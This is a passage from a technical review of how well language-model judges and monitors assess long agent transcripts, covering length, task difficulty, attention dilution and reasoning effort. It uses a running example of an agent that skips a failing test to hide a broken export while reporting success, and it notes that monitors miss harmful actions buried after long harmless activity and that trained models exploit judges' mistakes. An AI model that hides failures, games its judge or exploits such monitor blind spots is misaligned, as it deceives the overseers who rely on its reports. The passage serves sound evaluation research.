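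When the pairs are sorted by number of turns rather than tokens, the language models are more accurate on the longest runs than on the shortest. They averaged 60.2% on runs of one to five turns and 65.8% on runs of more than 30, while the scalar reward models fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. The comparison is rough because many of the shortest runs come from one task family, in which the agent has no suitable tool and should say so or answer directly. Still, it suggests that the sharp drop in accuracy above 32,000 tokens comes from a few pairs with very large amounts of text, and does not apply to every run with many steps.

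Judges also differed widely on the same material. Wang and colleagues split multi-turn planning tasks into an easy set, with pairs of about 7,000 tokens, and a hard set, with pairs of about 13,000. GPT-5 scored 64% on the easy set and 46% on the hard one, while Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, scored 68% and 69%. Both lengths are small relative to either model's context window, so GPT-5's drop is unlikely to come from exceeding its window.

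Language models, including GPT-5.1, chose the winners that serve as the answer key, so if models judge long transcripts badly, the key is least reliable for the longest pairs. Human annotators checked 291 pairs, and two of them agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.71 and 0.86. But those figures don't measure how often either annotator agreed with the key.

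In research from May 2026, frontier models used as classifiers missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity. More reasoning reversed only part of this increase.

### Choosing between two answers about a long text

The most recent accuracy figures by length are much more favourable, at least for one model. Subramanian's November study, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), compared 14 decision models with larger language models as judges. A decision model returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text, which makes it fast and cheap. One of the study's eleven benchmarks was LongRewardBench, in which the judge reads a long context and picks the better of two responses.

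The table shows accuracy in percent on the 216 items that were short enough for Kev-4B, a decision model with four billion parameters.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
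| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.6 averages 81% accuracy and shows no trend with length. Kev-4B is only five points behind it at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy drops 19 points by 8,000 tokens and is below chance at 64,000.

The last column deserves little weight because it rests on nine items, of which GPT-5.6 got eight right and Kev-4B got four. Eight out of nine is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to almost 100%. Pooling the four longer groups gives 157 items and steadier figures. Accuracy falls from 83% in the 4,000-token group to 80% in the longer groups for GPT-5.6, from 80% to 69% for Opus 5.5, from 73% to 70% for Haiku 5.5, and from 78% to 57% for Kev-4B. Kev-4B's fall is well outside the margin of error, but Opus 5.5's is not and may be due to chance. The test also can't show that GPT-5.6's accuracy stays the same as transcripts get longer. It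 changes by less than three points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, but with so few items, the data are compatible with a true fall of up to 18 points.

Judges that perform equally well on short texts can differ widely on long ones. Jev 1.14 and pplx-decider 1.2, two of the stronger decision models, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on five benchmarks with ordinary inputs. On all 243 items of LongRewardBench, however, both scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 81.3%. A developer who chose a judge by its score on short texts could easily pick one that does much worse than the alternatives on long ones.

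A small context window can make a model look like a poor judge. Another model, d1-ultra, has a window of only 32,000 tokens, and Subramanian marked it wrong on every item it rejected. It scored 73.8% on the items it answered but 45.9% overall, which looks like guessing.

How far these findings apply to agents is uncertain, because the contexts in LongRewardBench are mostly not agent transcripts. The benchmark's judge evaluates two responses that share a long background text, whereas a judge of agent transcripts has to evaluate the long text itself.

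### Where the gap has closed

These results probably disagree largely because the judges had to give different kinds of verdict. A judge choosing between two answers about a long text can look up the passages on which the answers differ. A judge comparing two runs has to follow both, and one listing every error has to check everything. This explanation fits the results of the reading tests, but the judging tests can't confirm it because they used different models and material.

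The effect of length also depends on the material being judged. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the items in six datasets by the length of the judged output and found no consistent relationship between length and accuracy. On one dataset, all four judges did better on fairly short outputs than on the shortest or the longest. On another, some judges were more accurate on longer outputs.

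| Verdict | Judges | Length of input | Has the accuracy gap closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two answers about a long text | GPT-5.6 | 4,000 to 64,000 tokens | Apparently, up to 32,000; too few items beyond |
| Better of two answers about a long text | Kev-4B | 4,000 to 64,000 | No, accuracy drops by 8,000 |
| Better of two transcripts | GPT-5 and other models of its generation | Up to about 47,000 for the pair | No, with a sharp drop above 32,000 |
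| Whether a transcript contains a harmful action | Frontier models of early 2026 | With 800,000 tokens of added activity | No |
| Every error, with its place and category | GPT-5.6 Sol | Averages of 287,000 and 617,000 | No, 22% on the shorter set and 4% on the longer |

The one favourable row concerns a verdict that agent developers seldom need. But it shows that a current model can weigh evidence across 32,000 tokens about as well as across 4,000, so it is doubtful that the collapse in Plan-RewardBench would recur in full with GPT-5.6 as the judge. Testing that would be easy because Wang and colleagues have released the pairs and the evaluation scripts.

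The table doesn't cover the simplest verdict on a run, whether the agent did what the user asked. Subramanian tested this on 292 web-agent runs labelled by human experts, but the judges saw only shortened records. These contained the goal, a list of actions with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters a step, and the final page cut to 12,000 characters. Opus 5.5 ranked the runs well, rating a random successful run above a random failed one 93% of the time. But when it had to give a yes-or-no verdict, it recognised only 54% of the successful runs, because it was cautious about declaring success.

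That figure affects how to interpret the analysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, in which judges of web agents recognised far fewer of the successes in long transcripts than in short ones. A judge can miss half the successes in short transcripts just because it demands strong evidence before calling a run successful. Some of the drop on long transcripts might therefore come from judges growing more cautious as transcripts get longer, and changing their threshold for success could fix that part without making them better at reading.

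None of these tests reports how accurately judges rate the quality of an agent's work at several lengths above 64,000 tokens. TRAIL covers that range, but it reports only averages for two sets of tasks and a correlation. Suitable material exists, since *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges assess progress at every step of computer-use runs that can last hundreds of steps. None of the tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 as a judge either. There is therefore still no measurement of whether the best current model can judge a 500,000-token coding run as reliably as a 5,000-token one, although runs of that size are the main reason to want a million-token window for judging.

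## Whether length itself or harder material lowers accuracy

Judges did worse on longer transcripts in most tests so far, but length may not be the cause, because longer transcripts also tend to come from harder tasks and contain more mistakes. A longer usable context would help a judge that loses track of a long text, but would do little for one that cannot identify which of several mistakes made the run fail.

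### How difficulty can look like length

Suppose a developer tests a judge on 300 transcripts, 100 of each length. The figures are invented.

| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Long | 20 | 80 | 90% | 60% | 66% |

The judge's overall accuracy falls by 18 points from short to long transcripts because the long ones include a larger share of harder tasks. Among tasks of equal difficulty, the judge is as accurate on long transcripts as on short ones.

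The same split works for any judge. Let a(n, d) be its accuracy on transcripts of length n and difficulty d, and let p(d | n) be the share of transcripts of length n that have difficulty d. The change in overall accuracy A from short transcripts (S) to long ones (L) is then the sum of two parts:

A(L) − A(S) = length effect + mix effect

length effect = Σ p(d | L) × [a(L, d) − a(S, d)]

mix effect = Σ [p(d | L) − p(d | S)] × a(S, d)

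Both sums run over the levels of difficulty. In the table, the length effect is zero and the mix effect is −18 points.

Studies of judges usually report only how overall accuracy changes with length. *DeFA* (2026), for example, presents a method for finding the step that caused a failure and tests it on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. The method named the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Some of that drop is expected because longer runs have more steps to choose from. If typical runs in the two groups have 20 and 65 steps, a random guess would be right 5% and 1.5% of the time. By that estimate, the method did slightly better on the longer runs relative to guessing. The results also don't show whether the longer runs came from harder tasks.

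*CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in the prompt, also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Every model did worse with longer material, and the paper suggests both that there is more to learn and that models may reason less well over long inputs.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) separates length from difficulty, though for coding agents rather than judges. Its harder tasks require longer chains of dependent repairs and also expose the agent to more text. Among runs with similar prompt sizes, scores still fell as the chains got longer. Scores also kept falling beyond chains of four repairs, although prompt size grew little. Difficulty therefore lowers scores independently of length, but this analysis doesn't show how much length adds to the effect.

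### More errors, but only one that decides the outcome

Long failed runs tend to contain many errors, most of which don't explain the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* examined 50 failed runs from two benchmarks that had already marked the critical error in each run, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the agent succeed. Three computer science students then looked for all the errors in these runs and had to cite evidence for each one. An error counted only if all three found it.

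The runs contained 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per run, and longer runs had more. Of the 331 noncritical errors, the agents later repaired 205. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 went unrepaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later step relied on.

A judge can therefore find a real error and still give the wrong answer. If it noticed all eight errors in a run but chose among them at random, it would be right one time in eight.

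*TRAJDEBUG* also tested whether seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could name the critical step in seven sets of failed runs. The table shows the models' average accuracy on each set.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 9 | 40% |
| GAIA research questions | 29 | 30% |
| Customer service | 29 | 46% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 | 18% |
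| Online shopping | 52 | 22% |
| Simulated household tasks | 60 | 13% |
| Coding | 120 | 14% |

Accuracy tends to fall as runs get longer, but it can differ greatly between runs of the same length. The research and customer-service runs both average 29 steps, yet the models scored 16 points higher on customer service, and all seven did better on it. The coding runs were twice as long as the household runs but no harder to diagnose. The prompts also cut off long transcripts, so some low scores on the longest runs may be due to evidence missing from the prompt.

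People find the coding runs harder too. Two annotators chose the same critical step 91% of the time in the customer-service runs but only 67% of the time in the coding runs, even though they could see the failing tests and suggestions from three models. The 67% excludes 24 of the original 110 coding runs, because no two of the three annotators agreed on the critical step in those runs. If informed people disagree about the answer, a judge that reads the transcript better will not necessarily score higher.

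### Harder requests at the same length

Difficulty can also vary while length stays almost fixed. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) generated 3,808 short workflows, each needing two to five tool calls. They wrote every request in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The hard version is more ambiguous, but the correct tool calls are the same.

Five models planned the calls. Six judges, ranging from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, then scored each plan on its choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request the plan covered. A program scored the same plans against the known answer. Alignment measures how closely a judge's scores match the program's. It is 100% when they match exactly, and would average about 50% if they were unrelated.

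When the judges could not see the correct calls, their alignment was 6 to 17 points lower on hard requests than on easy ones. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges had similar alignment on hard requests, from 77% to 82%. The full results range more widely, from 69% on the smallest model's plans to 85% on Llama 3.3 70B's. But on any one model's plans, the six judges were within five points of each other. Averaged over all five planning models, the best judge scored less than two points higher than the worst.

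Part of this convergence may come from leniency, because the prompt told judges to give full marks by default. If several judges give full marks to everything, they all have the same alignment, which equals the average mark the plans deserve. That average drops on hard requests because the planning models make more mistakes. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by at most one point on plans from the three stronger models, but by four to six points on plans from the two weaker ones.

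Length cannot explain the judges' drop in alignment, whether ambiguous requests confused them or they were too lenient about more frequent mistakes. A larger context window would not help them judge a plan of five tool calls.

### Adding text without changing the task

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to a problem that a model already solves. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. The problems tested arithmetic, general knowledge and programming.

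They also checked whether the models could still find the facts, by asking for a word-for-word recitation. With the essays added, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24%.

Du and colleagues then made the padding easier to ignore by replacing the essays with blank spaces. The two small open models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, generally lost less accuracy, but still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. In the most extreme version, the researchers prevented the two models from attending to the padding, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 points, so attention to irrelevant text cannot fully explain the loss. They relate the loss to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training.

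Shortening the input restored most of the lost accuracy. In one test, Mistral 7B first recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from its recitation alone. This raised its score on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding from 36% to 67%, close to the 71% it reached without padding.

Larger models lost less accuracy. With blank padding, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost up to 11 points on programming but gained on arithmetic. The paper also reports that Claude lost 68 points on general knowledge, but Claude's figures may contain a copying error because two of its four tasks have identical scores at every length.

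In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran a similar test on newer reasoning models, placing passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. The extra text lowered scores by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 4 to 7 points for three other models, and 10 points for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's score did not fall, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by 21 points.

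Rodionov and colleagues also ran 30 of the mathematics problems 50 times each on two of the models, with and without the Shakespeare. Most of the loss in accuracy was on problems of medium or high difficulty. The gap between a(L, d) and a(S, d) in the equation above is therefore wider for hard tasks, and long transcripts contain more of those. A padding test that uses easy problems will probably underestimate how much length lowers a judge's accuracy on difficult runs.

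### Where the relevant text lies

The position of the relevant text can matter as much as the total length. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems surrounded by other text, with the target problem either in the middle of the prompt or at the end. The table shows accuracy for five of the models when the prompt had 64,000 tokens and the surrounding text was similar problems with worked solutions.

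| Model | Target at the end | Target in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

Length alone does not explain the collapse in accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash. The model scored 96% with the target at the end of an 8,000-token prompt. With 64,000 tokens of news and encyclopaedia text as filler, it did slightly better when the target was in the middle than when it was at the end. When the filler was solved problems and the target was in the middle, 98% of its wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, so it was probably answering a filler problem instead of the target.

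The four newer models in the table do better with solved problems as filler, but with unanswered questions as filler they still lost between 16 and 56 points when the target moved to the middle. The largest loss, for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was at only 8,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more at 8,000 tokens than at 64,000. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, but losses that large at 8,000 tokens suggest that similar-looking material can mislead a model well before the prompt gets long.

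A judge should be less likely to answer the wrong question, because the developer can put the judge's instructions at the end of the prompt. But the developer can't control where in the transcript the fault appears, and a transcript may contain dozens of nearly identical test runs.

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how response length and the position of flaws affect a judge's accuracy. They planted factual errors or harmful remarks in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put harmless text at the same points in matching responses. The judge, GPT-4o, was less accurate on longer responses and when the flaws were in the middle. Longer responses contained more flaws, one per thousand tokens, which should have made the flawed responses easier to spot. Length had less effect on a small classifier trained to score responses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current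 judge might well do better at these lengths.

### Whether padding resembles a transcript

Padding a prompt with 25,000 blank spaces is an artificial test because the blanks are easy to ignore, whereas many steps in a real run bear on the verdict. A model that fails the test may only be reacting to a strange prompt, and one that passes has shown that it can skip irrelevant text, which is a small part of judging.

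The objection is right about the successes. Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions equally well after passages of Shakespeare, but that does not show it could judge a long coding run. The failures are more informative, because text that a model can safely ignore should be the easiest kind to handle. Ordinary prose lowered accuracy, as strange prompts did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, filler that resembled the task lowered accuracy far more than unrelated prose did, and the steps of a transcript resemble one another. Martin and Roger's test in *Classifier Context Rot* comes closest to real use. It put harmful actions after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity, and length made the models perform worse there too.

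A better-controlled experiment could add the same routine steps to both runs in each of Mohammadi's support-desk pairs, though this would give the judge more to check as well as more to read.

### What a longer usable context could remove

A judge that could use unlimited context would lose no accuracy to transcripts too long for its window, irrelevant text around the evidence, or distance between the evidence and the question. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) suggests that this would help, but only to a point. Judges of code were more accurate when the whole prompt fitted in their windows than when it had to be cut, but even on the prompts that fitted, most did not match the best model.

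The other losses in accuracy would remain. The judge would still have to identify which one of seven or eight errors mattered, interpret ambiguous requests and confirm that every step of a sound run was correct. It could also still confuse similar steps, since models do that even in short prompts.

How much length and harder material each lower accuracy probably depends on how long the transcript is. Several of the newer models lost little or no accuracy with 64,000 tokens of solved problems in their context, while harder material lowered judges' accuracy by up to 17 points on plans of a few tool calls. For a current frontier judge, harder material is therefore probably the main reason for lower accuracy on transcripts of tens of thousands of tokens. At several hundred thousand tokens, length itself contributes substantially, as the misses after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity show. No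 study has measured both effects on the same transcripts, so we can't yet separate them more exactly.

In the date filter example, suppose the agent had skipped the failing test 300 steps after making the edit that broke the export. A judge with a longer usable context would be more likely to connect the two. It would still have to decide whether the edit or the skipped test was the critical error, which is just as hard in the six-step run.

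## What extended reasoning adds to a judge

A long transcript gives a judge more text to search and often a harder question to answer. The optimistic argument relies on reasoning to correct the resulting mistakes. Going over the evidence again may help a judge that drew the wrong conclusion from it, but not one that never found it.

### How writing things down helps

A language model generates text one token at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each token. A judge that answers immediately has to find, combine and weigh the evidence within the computation for a few tokens. Reasoning first lets a judge spread this work over thousands of tokens, because it can read everything it has already written when generating each new token.

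In the version of the date filter run where the agent skips the failing test 300 steps after breaking the export, a reasoning judge could work through the transcript as follows:

1. It restates the rules, such as what the developer asked for and that disabling a test to hide a failure counts as a fault. The rules now stand next to the verdict instead of hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.
2. It copies out the relevant passages: the test failure, the edit that skipped the test and the final report. These were 300 steps apart in the transcript but are a few lines apart in the reasoning.
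3. It checks the steps in turn, asking of each edit whether it did what the agent intended and whether the tests still passed. The notes keep track of what it has already settled.
4. It revises its verdict. A draft verdict that the work is sound conflicts with the copied passage about the skipped test, and the judge can change its mind before it answers.

Du and colleagues' recitation test with Mistral 7B shows how much copying alone can achieve. But Mistral solved each problem with only its recitation in context, whereas a reasoning judge still has the whole transcript there.

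Extended reasoning helps only if the judge finds the right passages. If it misses the edit that skipped the test, it will reason from the request, the passing tests and the positive final report, all of which suggest that the run was sound. More reasoning may only add detail to a wrong verdict.

### Why a long input can hide a passage

Language models retrieve earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* that this mixing dilutes the relevant information as the input grows.

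In the simplest case, an input has T tokens, of which one is relevant and scores s points more than each of the others. Its attention weight is

w = e^s / (e^s + T − 1)

If s is 10, e^s is about 22,000. The relevant token easily outweighs any single competing token, but the combined weight of the competing tokens grows with their number.

| Length of input (tokens) | Weight of the relevant token when s = 10 | Score needed for a weight of 50% |
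|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 13.8 |

Solving the equation for s gives the score that a chosen weight requires:

s = ln(T − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

The score therefore has to grow like ln T, which means by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length.

Other tokens that score close to the relevant one can cause the same problem in a short input. If m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant token, its attention weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^−Δ). For example, suppose the relevant token is in the last of 40 test results, and each of the 39 earlier results contains a token that scores within one point of it. The relevant token then gets at most 6.5% of the attention, however short the rest of the transcript is.

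Reasoning does not automatically solve this problem, because the model generates reasoning tokens with the same attention mechanism. Bansal and colleagues prove that the share of the relevant token's information that a reasoning token can carry is at most the attention weight it gives that token. If every reasoning token gives the skipped test a weight of 2%, generating thousands more adds little.

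However, the proof shows only that reasoning cannot make up for a failed search. It does not rule out reasoning that makes the search succeed. A single reasoning token that gives the relevant passage a high weight may be enough for the judge to start copying that passage, and later tokens can then use the copy. The scores also depend on what the model is writing at the time, so the question "Did the agent disable any tests?" should match the edit better than a general instruction to look for faults.

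The calculation also simplifies how models work. It covers a single attention step, whereas a real model combines many across its layers. It also assumes that all the irrelevant tokens compete equally. If 99% of a million tokens had negligible scores, the other 10,000 would leave the relevant token with about 69% of the attention, as in the first row of the table. Training can also raise the scores of relevant tokens, and an increase of only 4.6 points would keep that share the same when going from 10,000 to a million competing tokens. Selective attention like Savant's reduces the number of competing tokens, provided that it selects the right passage. Claude Mythos 5's high score on GraphWalks Parents shows that a current model can do direct lookups at a million tokens despite dilution.

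### Planted faults in code and bank records

Bansal and colleagues tested their argument on two tasks that resemble judging. In one, they planted a one-line bug in a real code repository, and the model had to name the file and line from a short description of the bug. In the other, a log of bank transfers contained one faulty transaction, such as one with a wrong sum or a payment that went through twice, and the model had to identify the transaction and the type of fault. In both tasks, the researchers kept the fault the same and added more code or transfers around it.

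They used small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped on short inputs, but its benefit shrank as the inputs grew, until accuracy was close to what the models achieved without it. The four-billion-parameter model had the following results with reasoning:

| Task | Input tokens | Accuracy | Attention on the relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in code | 512 | 50% | 64% |
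| Bug in code | 2,050 | 22% | 38% |
| Bug in code | 10,000 | 10% | 12% |
| Faulty transfer | 512 | 36% | 46% |
| Faulty transfer | 2,536 | 6% | 22% |
| Faulty transfer | 9,560 | 1% | 4% |

Accuracy and attention fell together, as the dilution argument predicts, but both could have fallen for another reason. Better evidence comes from a method that briefly trains the model on each input, changing only the parameters that determine what it looks for. On the longest bank log, this raised attention from 4% to 25% and accuracy from 1% to 8%. On inputs of 512 tokens, reasoning did better than this method on both tasks. This is consistent with reasoning helping the model use evidence it has found but doing little to help it search.

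Dilution probably does not explain the whole decline. With the extra training, attention on the relevant tokens in the bank logs fell only from 42% to 25% as the logs grew, yet accuracy fell from 28% to 8%. The reasoning budget of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens may also have been too small. The model could not have copied out the 9,560-token log within it, let alone checked the arithmetic in every line. A judge with a small reasoning budget could fail on a long transcript for the same reason.

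The model's collapse at 2,500 tokens, only a few pages of text, also suggests that these tasks were too hard for it. On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, code and conversations, reasoning helped larger models more. It raised the average score by 1 point for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 6.5 for the 4-billion, 10 for the 8-billion and almost 15 for a 32-billion. The largest model's score on long conversation histories, the closest match to agent transcripts, rose from 47% to 78%. So reasoning can still help a lot on long inputs if the model is strong enough.

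However, all four models scored lower with reasoning on GovReport, which asks for summaries of long government reports. Automatic scores for summaries are crude, but the result is relevant to judging because a decision to approve a run has to take in the whole transcript, as a summary has to cover the whole document.

### Judging an agent's steps with and without reasoning

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues tested 20 judges on real agent transcripts. Eight pairs of these judges allow a comparison with and without reasoning. Some pairs are two modes of one model, and others are two closely related versions. The table shows how often each judge's labels for individual steps matched the experts' labels, and how often the judge found the first error.

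| Judge | Steps, without reasoning | Steps, with reasoning | First error, without | First error, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507) | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
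| Qwen3 4B | 55.9% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 58.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

Reasoning improved step accuracy in all eight pairs and first-error accuracy in six. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from reasoning, and a third version of it, tuned for chat, found the first error in 61.1% of transcripts, more than the reasoning version did. Fan and colleagues suggest that chat tuning suits long exchanges with users and tools.

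These differences probably understate the value of writing out an analysis before labelling, because every judge, with or without a reasoning mode, was prompted to analyse each step in turn before giving its labels. The comparison therefore measures what a reasoning mode adds to a written analysis, not what it adds to an immediate answer.

Averaging the eight pairs' gains for each set of tasks gives a rough check on whether reasoning helps more on longer runs:

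| Task set | Average steps per run | Average gain in first-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 3.6 | 2.3 points |
| GAIA (research questions) | 6.5 | 6.6 points |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 10.4 | 3.9 points |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.2 | 6.5 points |

Reasoning helped least on the shortest runs, but the gains don't rise steadily as runs get longer, and the task sets differ in much more than length.

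Fan and colleagues also looked at the longest quarter of the runs in each task set. All the judges did worse on these, with step accuracy falling by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7. Gemini 3 Flash lost a lot of accuracy without reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it, although it still lost at least 10.8 points on first errors if the ranges include the reasoning version. Fan and colleagues don't report the same protective effect for any other model.

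The longest quarter of runs is also not very long. Even in customer service, only about a fifth of runs have 16 or more steps. The result shows that a reasoning mode can make one judge steadier over about a dozen extra steps, but it is weak evidence about runs of several hundred steps.

Reasoning can also introduce mistakes. Among the judges' errors, Fan and colleagues found cases of overthinking, in which a judge marked a correct step as wrong because it read too much into a rule or invented a constraint. On a long run, this could lead a judge to reject a sound transcript, since one false alarm is enough. The judges also missed small factual errors and policy violations buried in long messages, which fits the idea that a judge can't reason about a passage it has overlooked. Overall, the two judges that the researchers examined most closely labelled too many steps as correct.

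A further experiment shows that the benefit of reasoning can depend on the instructions. Judges picked one of eight attempts at each GAIA question, using their verdicts on the outcome and on the steps. DeepSeek V3.2 picked a correct attempt 49.1% of the time without reasoning and 64.2% with it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers dropped the rule that a mistake also counts against later steps that depend on it: DeepSeek then picked a correct attempt 52.8% of the time without reasoning and 50.9% with it. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 questions, so chance may account for some of these differences.

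### Which judges benefit

Research on short inputs suggests that reasoning helps weak judges more than strong ones. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), Xiong, Ge and colleagues had judges compare two responses to a question about an image, using one criterion at a time, such as clarity or factual accuracy. Reasoning raised the accuracy of two judges with 8 billion parameters each by 2 to 14 points. For two judges with 32 and 38 billion parameters, the change ranged from a 1.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain. This may be because larger judges are already more accurate without reasoning and so have less room to improve, as *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) proposes.

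Some judges do not improve with more reasoning. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at two effort settings. The higher setting raised its reasoning tokens per proof from about 2,400 to 10,400 and quadrupled the cost, but its agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84%. Ten verdicts changed, but the corrections and new errors cancelled out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did improve, from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

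These findings may not carry over to long transcripts. The typical response in Multi-Crit is about 160 words long, and a large model may well be able to compare two such responses without writing out its reasoning, but it is less likely to manage this with a 300-step run. In Bansal and colleagues' results on long documents, the largest model gained the most from reasoning, and in AgentProcessBench the judge with the largest gain in finding first errors was also the most accurate.

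Reasoning effort can also matter when developers use a judge's scores to train another model, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges trained to reason at different levels of effort. The models trained against the low-effort judge earned high scores sooner, but more by exploiting the judge than by giving better answers.

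### Long inputs make models reason less

A judge benefits from reasoning only if it does the reasoning, and irrelevant text can make a model stop early. When Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems, all five models they tested wrote less reasoning than they did without it. The reduction ranged from 14% for Gemini 3 Flash to 51% for gpt-oss-120b. They also tested two of the models with mathematical lemmas and proofs instead of Shakespeare, and the reasoning shrank about as much.

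Most of the reasoning that disappeared was checking. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that. In another test, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from almost complete reasoning and let the model continue. It finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often. Added text also made the model more confident. It gave the highest confidence rating to 62% of its partial solutions with no added text and to 90% of the same solutions with 16,000 tokens of it.

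For a judge, this would mostly affect the last step listed above, revising the verdict. The judge might find the skipped test, form a first impression and stop before checking whether the developer had approved skipping it.

Making the models think longer recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and it helped more when the researchers removed the plays from the context. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning that two models had written with the plays in their context. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still there and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it reached when given only the problems. Qwen3.5-27B improved less in both cases.

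Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Rodionov and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text, and its reasoning returned almost to its normal length. But 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points before training.

Shorter reasoning does not always make a model much less accurate. After an unrelated exchange earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on difficult science questions but lost less than one point of accuracy. None of these experiments involved judging. A longer transcript gives a judge more to check, which could lead it to write more reasoning, but its reasoning may still grow more slowly than the amount it has to check.

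### Varying the budget on long runs

*OSWorld-Pro* most directly tests how much a judge's reasoning effort matters on long transcripts. Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest) read each computer-use run in a single request. The input was mostly screenshots and averaged about 145,000 tokens. Each judge received a list of subgoals, about nine per task on average. For every step, it had to identify which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table shows how often the judges were right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run. Human reviewers working independently scored 95.6%.

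| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| Low | 89.1% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Medium | 92.9% | 89.6% | 85.1% |
| High | 93.7% | 92.2% | 84.0% |
| Extra high | 93.9% | 92.6% | 87.3% |
| Maximum | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.2% |

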